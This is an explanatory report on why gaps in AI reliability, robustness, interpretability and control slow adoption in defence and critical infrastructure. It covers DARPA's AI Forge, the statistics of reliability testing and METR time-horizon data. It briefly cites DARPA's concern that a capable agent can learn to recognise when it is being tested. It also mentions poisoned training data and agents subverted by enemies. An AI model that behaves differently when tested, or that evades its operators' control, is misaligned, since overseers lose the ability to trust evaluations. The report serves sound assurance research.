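# Why gaps in interpretability, robustness and control hold back AI in defence and critical infrastructure

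## What do reliability, robustness, interpretability and control mean for weapons and infrastructure?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan supply routes, guide uncrewed vehicles and find targets. Power companies, railways and factories use it to predict breakdowns, balance loads and spot abnormal readings. Much of the underlying technology comes from commercial developers, but weapons officers and grid controllers often cannot tolerate the errors that those developers' ordinary customers usually can. Before relying on a system, officers and controllers want reason to believe it will behave as they intend. Engineers divide those reasons into reliability, robustness, interpretability, control and assurance, though official documents define these terms in slightly different ways.

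The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that binds British defence projects, describes AI as machines doing tasks that normally need human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do them. Most of the difficulty comes from this learning, because a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes the rules the model follows.

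### The basic terms, applied to one classifier

For example, an image classifier might label vehicles in aerial photographs as military or civilian. Its developer tries it on a test set, a collection of labelled photographs not used in training, and it labels 98% of them correctly.

That figure measures *capability*, meaning what a system can do at its best or on average, usually as a benchmark score. If only 2 in 100 of the test photographs show military vehicles, a program that answers "civilian" every time also scores 98, even though it misses every military vehicle. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks developers to consider false positives and false negatives, and to pair any accuracy figure with a test set that represents the conditions of expected use.

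*Reliability* is the probability that a system does its task correctly, over a stated time or number of uses, in stated conditions. The classifier's 98 per cent accuracy figure comes with neither a duration nor conditions. If errors occur independently, at a rate of 2 in every 100, the chance of classifying 35 photographs without a mistake is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 per cent. For 100 photographs it is about 13 per cent. Conditions can matter even more. Suppose an aircraft carries the same classifier over a road where one vehicle in 1,000 is military, and it is still 98 per cent accurate on both military and civilian vehicles. Among 100,000 vehicles, it will correctly flag 98 of the 100 military ones but also wrongly flag 1,998 of the 99,900 civilian ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 will be right.

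*Robustness* is how well a system keeps performing when conditions differ from those of training and testing. If the test photographs came from the same region, season and cameras as the training photographs, the 98 is little evidence of how the classifier will perform in snow, in dust or with a different lens. Engineers call such a mismatch between training or test data and the data in use a *distribution shift*. The UK Ministry of Defence instead defines a robust system as one that handles inputs outside its intended design and responds appropriately. By that definition, a classifier that declines to label an unfamiliar scene has behaved robustly, even though it has stopped doing its job. The ministry also concedes that developers probably cannot identify every such input in advance.

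*Adversarial robustness* is the same property under deliberate attack. Average error rates are badly misleading here because an enemy, unlike the weather, looks for the classifier's weak points. An opponent who finds one paint scheme that makes a tank pass for a lorry will put it on every tank. A classifier that errs on 2 in 100 photographs taken when nobody is trying to fool it can then get nearly every photograph of those tanks wrong.

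*Interpretability* is the ability to explain and predict a system's behaviour, either from its internal workings or from systematic study of its outputs. This definition covers both what NIST calls explainability, which concerns the mechanism, and what it calls interpretability, which concerns what an output means for the system's purpose. If every military vehicle in the training set stood on the pale gravel of one proving ground, the classifier may have learned to recognise gravel. Its score stays at 98 because the test photographs show the same gravel, but an analyst who found that the classifier relied on gravel would know to expect failures elsewhere.

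People disagree about how much an operator needs an explanation of a network's decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that individual decisions can be difficult or impossible to explain, and holds that effectiveness and performance are what matter. Assurance must then depend on testing. That position is defensible, but it requires someone to think of the tests that would expose a flaw. In the gravel example, only a test on different ground would have done so.

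*Control* is the ability to keep a system to what its operators intend and permit, and to correct or stop it when it does something else. This report uses the word as *AI Forge* does, for techniques that make AI systems reliably carry out human intent. *AI Forge* is a guide for university researchers from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. This meaning is broader than the control engineer's sense of regulating a valve or a motor, and it includes more than containing a model that may be working against its operators.

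For the classifier, control includes whether operators can set how sure the model must be before it applies a label, send doubtful cases to a person, and withdraw the model quickly. It also includes whether the model was trained towards the right goal. Suppose the developer counted every error equally, but the commander considers labelling an ambulance as a military vehicle far worse than missing a lorry. The classifier then does what its training rewarded, and its score of 98 counts as a success. DARPA calls such cases failures of intent, as distinct from classic software bugs. The guide traces them to training objectives that do not capture what people wanted, and to abilities that worked in training but fail badly in a new situation.

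*Assurance is* confidence, justified by evidence that others can check, that a system is fit for a stated use. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* draws that evidence partly from the system's development and partly from the system itself. For large systems, engineers organise the evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. A *safety case* is an assurance case about safety.

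The classifier's score of 98 can form part of such an argument once outsiders can check where the photographs came from, who labelled them and how closely they resemble the place of use. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes, as many AI developers do not, between *test data*, which the development team uses to judge when a model has had enough training, and *verification data*, which a separate team uses to check the result independently. By that standard, the 98 is only a test result, because the classifier's own developers measured it.

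### A ladder of uses

Under the same directive, confidence in a system should match how much people rely on it, so whether a score is good enough depends on the use. The table lists five uses of the vehicle classifier and a similar one that monitors railway track, in rough order of consequence.

| Use | Vehicle classifier | Track classifier | What stands between an error and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
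| Office work | Sorts an archive of old photographs | Sorts old footage for a training course | Whoever reads the result |
| Decision support | Highlights vehicles for an analyst | Highlights possible obstructions for a dispatcher | A person who weighs the output against other sources |
| Recommendation for approval | Proposes a vehicle as a target | Proposes an order to stop a train | A person who accepts or refuses |
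| Closed-loop control | Steers the aircraft to keep a vehicle in view | Applies the brakes | Limits and safety systems that engineers built beforehand |
| Selecting and engaging targets | Picks out a vehicle and strikes it | No equivalent | Limits that people set before launch |

In office work, a failure mostly leads to lost time, embarrassment or a leaked document. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive excludes common office tools when their output carries little risk, though users still have to check that output. The directive does cover a language model in a personnel application, because mistakes there can affect someone's career.

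When AI supports a decision, its errors matter as much as the decision itself. A poor maintenance forecast can lead an engineer to scrap a sound part or miss a failing one, and a poor intelligence summary can distort a whole plan. These errors are harder to notice than a visible malfunction, and the ministry warns of plausible but incorrect outputs that mislead operators into bad decisions.

Once the system proposes a specific act, a failure can do as much harm as the act itself. The approver is there to prevent that, but an officer who has accepted fifty sound proposals in a row has little reason to study the fifty-first. *Automation bias* is this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The usual term "decision-support system" covers both this use and the previous one because a person formally decides in both, but it can hide how much of the decision is left to that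 person.

In closed-loop control, a sensor takes a reading, a controller computes a response, a valve or motor carries it out, and the sensor reads the result. No person approves each cycle, so a fault may run through many cycles before anyone notices it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists the death of employees or neighbours, the release of hazardous materials and environmental damage among the possible consequences of an incident. The loss of electricity or transport can also do economic harm far beyond the site.

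A weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action can kill civilians or friendly troops, which no later correction can undo. *Principles into Practice*, a set of guidance cards for British defence, warns that an unreliable system may cause loss of life, strategic disadvantage and breaches of international law. People still choose the mission, and may limit the area, the time and the kinds of target. The UK Ministry of Defence requires human involvement suited to the context throughout a system's life, and singles out AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, for special attention.

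The order is only approximate, because a false intelligence report that starts a war does more damage than a faulty thermostat. The technology also doesn't become more sophisticated higher up the ladder. Simple controllers have run closed loops for decades, while large language models in infrastructure are mostly found in business networks.

### Conventional software and learned models

Critical equipment has long depended on software, and engineers justify trust in conventional software with a chain of written evidence. They first state what the system must do, for example that a relief valve must open within a fifth of a second if the pressure in a vessel passes 10 bar. They divide that requirement into smaller ones, design a program to meet them, and record which lines of code serve which requirement. Reviewers read the design and the code. Testers try 9.9 bar, 10.1 bar and a dead sensor,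 and they can measure which lines their tests never ran. A certifier can trace any requirement to the code and a test result, or trace any line of code back to the reason it is there.

A learned model breaks this chain near the top. Developers train a model because nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, what makes a vehicle military. The training examples stand in for the missing requirement, which is why the UK Ministry of Defence wants evidence that data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The chain also breaks further down, because reviewers cannot read the model's parameters as they would read code. A reviewer could inspect every parameter without finding the part that deals with ambulances, because no single parameter does this.

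Updates are hard to test for a related reason. When engineers change a conventional program, they can trace which other routines depend on the altered one and focus their tests there. Retraining the classifier on snow scenes changes parameters that it also uses to classify desert scenes. Its performance on desert scenes may therefore get worse as it improves on snow, an effect called catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. The ministry therefore requires both old and new behaviour to be tested after every update. DARPA wants researchers to develop "diff testing", which compares the behaviour of successive versions of a model, much as programmers compare versions of their code.

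Conventional programs, like AI systems, contain errors, and neither kind is dependable outside its *operating envelope*, the conditions in which its designers meant it to work and for which it has approval. Some systems can also tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable. A route planner that occasionally picks a slow road may still be no riskier than the human planner it replaced, and the UK Ministry of Defence allows this kind of argument. The directive forbids the use of AI where "assurance risk" is too great. This is the chance that the assurance process itself falls short because requirements are vague, links from requirement to product are weak, or specific behaviour is unpredictable.

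### Operational technology

Power stations, waterworks and railways run on *operational technology* (OT), the computers and controllers that monitor and drive physical processes. Office computing is called information technology (IT). Typically, a control centre collects readings from field devices every few seconds and sends back new settings, while small industrial computers beside the machinery keep each process near its setting. Separate safety systems often back these up, designed to bring the plant to a safe state if a reading crosses a fixed threshold.

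An information-security programme typically protects confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. Operators of operational technology (OT) put safety first, availability second and confidentiality last, according to NIST. Availability matters because many OT processes run continuously, so rebooting a component may be unacceptable, and operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. A late response can be as bad as a wrong one. Vendor and operator both need to test an update thoroughly before installation, and the system may then need revalidating. Equipment typically stays in place for 10 to 15 years, against three to five for IT.

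Under those conditions, a new function has to bring a large benefit. An optimiser that cuts a plant's fuel bill looks much less attractive if it causes one unplanned shutdown a year, and if a vendor improves its model every few months, the customer has to repeat its testing each time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American infrastructure security agency CISA and its partners abroad, advises operators to consider whether an established technology already meets the need.

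Predictability here means more than repeatability. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for a new NIST profile, lists deterministic behaviour among the sector's stringent requirements, together with explainability, graceful degradation (losing performance by steps instead of all at once) and fail-safe operation (failing into a state that does no harm). A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Developers can often make a learned model deterministic by fixing its parameters and removing any built-in randomness. The track classifier will then give the same answer to the same photograph every time, but its operator still may not know how it will classify a slightly darker one.

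## Why is assurance, rather than capability, said to hold adoption back?

In July 2025 the White House named this kind of unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI in defence. The passage on interpretability, control and robustness in America's AI Action Plan (archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) says that engineers know in outline how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. According to the plan, this makes it hard to predict what a given system will do, and therefore hard to use advanced AI in defence, national security and other work "where lives are at stake".

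The White House made this claim cautiously, writing that unpredictability "can" cause the difficulty and naming no system that an agency had turned down. Predicting what a system will do also depends less on explaining it than the passage suggests. Doctors knew from long experience what aspirin does, and prescribed it for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The UK Ministry of Defence takes a similar view of AI, putting performance ahead of explanation.

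Elsewhere in AGORA's text of the plan, the White House argued more broadly that the bottleneck is not necessarily the supply of models and tools but their slow uptake, especially in large, established organisations. It blamed distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. The lack of standards fits the argument about assurance well, but complicated regulation fits it badly, because a company can have excellent evidence and still spend years on paperwork. The White House wanted national standards for AI in fields such as energy, which could settle how much evidence is enough, but it also wanted a "try-first" culture, in which organisations would presumably start using AI before they had much evidence.

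Trump's AI Action Plan recommends actions but does not order them, as Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* pointed out in July 2025. About 19 of the recommendations name the Department of Defense, including one for it to help write an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. The White House recommended that DARPA lead a research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness to deal with AI's unpredictability.

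### AI Forge

DARPA launched that programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026. Its partners are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In January the organisers had held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. DARPA reports that the participants agreed on fifteen research challenges, five in each of three "thrusts". Several of the challenges concern *agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, usually by operating other software.

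| Thrust | What DARPA asks researchers to do |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision; trace failures that emerge only after many steps, without looking inside the model; automate explanations and check that they are true; reconstruct why an agent took a sequence of actions; judge AI-produced science that goes beyond what experts know |
| Control | Build models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask for help; record where every component came from; confine what an agent can do and reach; correct an agent while it is running; design tests that predict performance in use |
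| Adversarial robustness | Limit the effect of poisoned training data; defend against attackers who probe and adapt; keep groups of agents working when an enemy has subverted some of them; protect models that go on learning in use; measure robustness well enough for certification |

DARPA argues that this work needs public money because the market neglects it. Military users need systems that act faster than people can supervise, keep secrets within their proper boundaries, fit into old equipment and pass strict certification. Companies underfund these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. That argument is plausible for certification and for defence against a determined enemy, but less so for confining agents, since a bank also wants an agent that cannot leak its customers' records and will pay for one. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, gave another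 reason in a DARPA announcement. The work needs the AI companies' large models and computing power together with the deep research done at universities.

DARPA hypothesizes that industry and federal agencies will adopt AI faster if researchers make progress in the three areas and share it before companies compete over products. Marge was less guarded in a letter to researchers, reprinted in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, calling the fifteen challenges the most pressing technical hurdles in adopting advanced AI. The agreement of so many chief AI officers carries some weight, because their job is to bring AI into their agencies. However, DARPA's list of challenges doesn't include any use that an agency wanted but gave up for lack of evidence. Solving most of the challenges would also make the systems better, not just easier to check, so if adoption then rose, it would be hard to tell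 whether better evidence or better systems had caused the rise.

As of October 2026, AI Forge's public record consists of plans and budgets. DARPA expected several projects a year, each lasting up to twelve months and costing between $750,000 and $3 million or more, according to its request for information to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026). The first round capped funding at $1.5 million per project, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the forum through which universities apply. In late August that site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, and in October DARPA's programme page listed no awards. DARPA takes the nearly 130 responses to its request as proof of urgent national demand, but they are better evidence that universities want research money than of what keeps commanders or grid operators from adopting AI.

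The overall budget is also unclear. A release from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, lists AI Forge with $40 million beside it among interests shared with NSF, but does not state who will pay or over how many years. At the first round's per-project ceiling, $40 million would cover 26 projects.

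The federal government also funds similar research outside AI Forge. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million defence grant for five universities to combine machine learning with logical reasoning so that systems draw more reliable conclusions. The US Department of Energy is funding work to protect the AI that detects faults and classifies events on the power grid (University of Arkansas News, *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI*, 2026).

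### Two other versions of the argument

Weapons buyers have long spoken of an "iron triangle" of speed, cost and capability, of which a programme can have at most two. *The New Iron Triangle*, published in 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), replaces cost with reliability for AI. An F-35 fighter costs over $100 million before running costs. By ARI's figures, the Pentagon pays nearly $200 million for a year's access to a leading company's models, which it can use for thousands of purposes. ARI concludes that cost no longer forces the choice, and that the Pentagon has chosen speed and capability over reliability. Its evidence includes a January 2026 memo in which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called for "wartime speed".

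ARI thinks the trade-off can be avoided. It points to Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that put developers, security staff and operations staff in one team and delivered war-planning software within months. Kessel Run is weak support for this view, because catching security flaws early in code does not reveal how a learned model will handle unfamiliar data. ARI also wants Congress to require reliability certification, modelled on airworthiness certificates.

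A larger problem with using ARI's account to explain slow adoption is that if the Pentagon gives up reliability to move fast, poor reliability is not yet stopping it from adopting AI. ARI expects the consequences to come later, in accidents and in systems that raise too many false alarms to be useful.

Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, blame inadequate testing. For *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, published in December 2025, they searched a large archive of research papers for studies that benchmark language models. The number of these studies grew from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025, but only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. A search of public papers misses any classified testing, so the true share may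 be higher.

Jensen and Atalan object that ordinary benchmarks pose fixed questions with clean data and clear measures of success, while a military staff works with missing reports, shifting orders and an enemy trying to deceive it. They would test a model as an army tests a junior staff officer, on whether it can interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. They also propose *uplift studies*, in which people do the same task with and without AI and researchers measure the difference. They warn that without such tests, adoption risks becoming "a faith-based enterprise".

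Decisions made on faith can lead to adoption as easily as prevent it, and CSIS worries at least as much about a military force making bad decisions faster as about one buying too little AI. DARPA also offers a research programme, ARI a certification law and CSIS a set of defence benchmarks, each as the remedy for the problem it describes. That is no reason to dismiss them, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if none of them had a remedy to promote.

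### The argument in premises

Put together, these statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Capable AI is now cheap and general.
2. Uses in which a failure could kill people or cut off essential services require evidence that failure is rare.
3. Present methods cannot supply that evidence for advanced AI.
4. The people who decide on those uses will not go ahead without it.

Those uses are therefore delayed, even where AI could already do the work well. The lack of assurance is then the *binding constraint*, the only obstacle whose removal would by itself increase adoption.

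Simple arithmetic shows how evidence could matter separately from performance. Suppose each use of a system brings a benefit B, each failure does harm H, and the system fails with probability p. Using it is worthwhile if B is greater than pH, which means p must be less than B/H. A program that drafts letters might save £10 each time and cost £100 when it makes a mistake, so it is worth using if it fails less than one time in ten. A controller that saves a power company £1,000 a day but could cause a £1 billion blackout must fail on fewer than one day in a million to be worth using.

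Nobody can observe p directly. Suppose the controller really fails on one day in ten million, but its record is only long enough to show that it fails on fewer than one day in a thousand. A cautious company will leave it off, although it is ten times more reliable than it needs to be. A more capable controller with the same record would stay off too, but the company would switch on the existing one if its record were better. If the controller really fails on one day in 100,000, however, the obstacle is its reliability, and more evidence would only confirm that the company was right to refuse.

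Each premise has a weak point. The first, that capability is cheap and general, fairly describes language models, but a system that recognises vehicles through one particular infrared sensor still needs its own data and training. CSIS's criticism also weakens this premise, since a model that does well in examinations and badly at staff work lacks a capability that the military needs. The second premise is the firmest, though the standard has to account for how often people fail at the same job. If a human controller causes blackouts more often than the machine would, holding the machine back leads to more blackouts.

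For the third premise, DARPA argues that today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how agents will perform in the real world, partly because a capable agent can learn to recognise when it is being tested. Whether any affordable amount of testing could show that failures are very rare is partly a statistical question.

The fourth premise often goes unstated, and it is the most doubtful. The power company in the example acts only on what the record proves. An army that is losing a war may act on its best guess, because waiting also causes deaths, which makes B much larger.

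### From missing evidence to non-use

Missing evidence can keep a system out of use. An authority may refuse to approve it, users may avoid it, or an accident may lead to its withdrawal.

Refusal is the most direct way that gaps in assurance hold adoption back. British defence rules already forbid AI where the assurance risk is too great, so a project that cannot produce the evidence should stop. DARPA asks for robustness tests that give the officials who authorise and certify systems a confidence they can defend. Refusals are easy to undercount, because a supplier who expects to fail certification may never apply, and an infrastructure operator who follows the advice to consider established technology first may never ask for a learned model.

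An approved system can also go unused. When fewer than one in 20 of a classifier's flags is right, as in the earlier road example, an analyst will soon stop looking at them. Much of the distrust that the White House blamed for slow uptake is of this kind, and a certificate may do little to reduce it, because operators judge a tool by how it behaves on their own shift. Operators can also trust a tool too much. ARI attributes the incidents in which Patriot missile batteries hit friendly forces to excessive trust in automation and to crews who lacked the tools and training to intervene.

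When people trust a system too much, they overlook the lack of evidence for that trust until an accident exposes it. Commanders may then withdraw the system, and regulators may suspend others like it, including some that were sound. Until then, adoption looks healthy, but the number of systems in service is a poor guide to how many will stay in use.

The remedies differ and can conflict. Officials need evidence they can check, while operators may need fewer false alarms or a clearer display. A persuasive but mistaken assurance case would speed up approval and make later withdrawal more likely.

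### What the argument predicts

If lack of assurance is the main constraint, AI should spread more slowly where errors do more harm. Language models should be common in office work and analysis well before learned models take over closed-loop control or target selection. That pattern would be only weak evidence for the assurance explanation, because slow procurement, poor data, military culture and limited industrial capacity would produce something similar. For example, an office subscription is easier to buy than a new turbine controller, whatever the assurance evidence for either.

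Cases in which evidence and capability change separately would be more informative. If a lack of assurance limits adoption, use in dangerous settings should rise when engineers find a better test or regulators accept a new kind of certificate, even if the model stays the same. It should not rise when a company releases a more capable model without new evidence about how it fails.

Among uses with similar stakes, adoption should come first where evidence is easier to gather. A railway can run an obstacle detector alongside its human drivers for a year, without acting on its output, and compare the two. An army can't test a system in advance against an enemy's next deception, and ARI notes that data representing armed conflict are hard to find.

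The argument assumes that decision-makers wait for assurance before they adopt AI. If armed forces widely used AI to pick targets without evidence that satisfied independent reviewers, that would count against the assumption. A defender could reply that accidents will lead to withdrawals later, but this can be tested only if the defender gives a date or a rate. For example, the defender could predict that, within five years, forces will withdraw systems they fielded on weak evidence more often than comparable systems they fielded on strong evidence.

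## How much testing would show that an AI system is reliable enough?

How much testing is enough depends first on how rare failures have to be. Industrial engineers often take that figure from IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that run continuously, such as a train's speed control, each level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. For functions that act only in an emergency, such as a valve that opens when pressure climbs too high, it limits the chance of failure when needed. Aviation is stricter. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, according to the Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues,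 2026).

The table gives the limit for each target and the amount of failure-free testing needed to support it at 95 per cent confidence.

| Target | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | Failures when needed, below | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) | 1 in 100 | 299 |
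| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion (340,000 years) | – | – |

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, and one use has no bearing on the next. It then gets through n uses without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence makes n large enough that a system at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

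(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Conversely, n trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact number of trials needed is 2,995. A computer can show a classifier that many photographs in minutes, but a railway that met one real obstacle a day would need just over eight years to complete that many trials.

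If a system fails at an hourly rate of λ, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), and the same reasoning gives T ≈ 3/λ. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but a thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 340 years. The power company's controller in the earlier example, which had to fail on fewer than one day in a million, would need to run for 8,200 years without a failure.

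A single failure raises the number of trials needed. The tester must allow for runs with one failure as well as none, so the condition becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, n rises from 2,995 to 4,742, and two failures raise it to about 6,300. Testers have to set the permitted number of failures beforehand, because adding trials until the system passes gives a bad system extra chances. Engineers who see a dangerous failure will usually repair its cause, and the trial count for the repaired version then starts again from zero.

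Good systems can also fail these tests. A system that makes a mistake once in 10,000 uses, a tenth of the limit, has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 2,995 uses without one. A supplier who wants a 95 per cent chance of passing needs a system that makes a mistake only about once in 58,000 uses.

### What software engineers concluded

In 1993 the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also examined two ways to avoid the enormous amount of testing required. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults, but these too require excessive testing. Fault-tolerant designs run several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail once in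 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, which undermines the assumption of independence, and proving independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as the designs were meant to avoid.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts that Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". The IEC recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but acknowledges elsewhere in the same standard that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

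Airliners nevertheless depend on software that nobody ran for a billion hours first. Certifiers rely largely on documents that trace requirements through to code and tests, but this tracing breaks down for learned models. Showing a given level of reliability through testing alone would take as many hours for conventional software as for AI, but this is a bigger problem for AI because there is less other evidence to rely on.

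Bayesian statisticians reply that testers rarely start from ignorance. Suppose that reviewers have studied a system's design and are 90 per cent sure that it is sound, in the sense that it will not fail during the test. If it is unsound, they assume that it fails once in 1,000 uses, because that is the hardest unacceptable rate to detect. After n clean uses, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is unsound as

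0.1 × 0.999^n / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This falls to 5 per cent after 747 uses, a quarter of the 2,995 that the first method required. That reduction helps when the target is 1 failure in 1,000 uses, but a quarter of 340,000 years is still 85,000 years. Reviewers who are more confident at the start need fewer tests, and those who are already 95 per cent sure need none. Their confidence then comes entirely from their own judgement, so others have to be able to check the reasons for it.

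With almost no prior knowledge, Bayesian methods give a system that has run for ten years without failure only about an even chance of running for another ten without failure. An AI developer may be able to justify more confidence by using evidence from earlier versions, simulations or a similar system in service elsewhere, provided these resemble the new system in the ways that affect its reliability.

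### How errors add up over a long task

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in a single use. If it gets each step right with probability r, and any wrong step spoils the result, it completes N steps with probability r^N. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step would complete only 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. To complete 99 per cent of them, it could get no more than about one step in 10,000 wrong. These figures are too pessimistic for work in which an agent can notice and correct its mistakes, but they are closer to the truth when a step is irreversible, such as cutting power to a hospital by mistake.

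METR, a research nonprofit, measures how AI agents' success falls as tasks get longer. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, give agents the same tasks, and fit a curve of the agents' success against the human time, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long agents work on them, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

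A simple model of the decline comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Statisticians call this a constant *hazard*. If T50 is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T50), and the length at which an agent succeeds with probability p is

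T50 × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80 per cent horizon is then 0.322 of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon is about 1/69 of it. Each further nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes, and 99.9 per cent of the time on tasks of about 83 seconds.

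METR also reports 80 per cent horizons, which allow a check of the model against three of Anthropic's systems.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older task set) | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5.2 h | 3 h 6 min |

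Ord judged the first result close enough, given the noise in the data. For Opus 4.5, the prediction is more than three times METR's 80 per cent figure. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the 80 per cent figures are not separate measurements. Still, in all three cases the 80 per cent horizon is shorter than a constant hazard would predict. A buyer who knows only the 50 per cent horizon is therefore likely to overestimate what an agent can do reliably.

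Nobody has a measurement to compare at 99 per cent. METR could not confidently estimate even a 95 per cent horizon from the data in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method. A 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability, but the growth rate does not show how long they are now.

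Getting a 99 per cent figure requires extending a curve, and the result depends heavily on which curve is chosen. For Opus 4.5, a constant hazard gives about 4 minutes. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, gives about 7 seconds if it passes through both of METR's figures. A Weibull curve through the same two points, which lets the hazard rise or fall with time, gives between 2 and 3 seconds. These figures are extrapolations, and nobody should write them into a contract.

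In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant hazard and accepted a new analysis that fitted Weibull curves to METR's results and found a falling hazard for every model. With a falling hazard, agents do better on very long tasks than his first model predicted and worse on short ones. Ord noted that the Weibull curve puts the 99 per cent horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic value and that the data do not show which is right. He called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

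### What repeated runs add

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that horizon curves cannot show a falling hazard. An agent could face two kinds of task, equally common at every length, with a half-life of one hour on the harder kind and ten hours on the easier kind. Its hazard within each kind is constant. At a length of ten hours, it completes half of the easier tasks and about one in a thousand of the harder ones. Nearly all its successes come from the easier kind, so the combined curve flattens as it would if the agent's hazard fell during a task.

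Zhao therefore looked at repeated attempts at the same task, comparing how often two attempts both succeed with how often one does. No model in METR's data showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in the older data, the comparison suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, this result depended on the choice of tasks, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only tasks whose human completion times were measured in actual attempts. Even a firm result could mean either that errors build up or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

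How often repeated attempts agree is the more useful finding for a tester. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites another analysis, which found that across METR's data, all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60 per cent.

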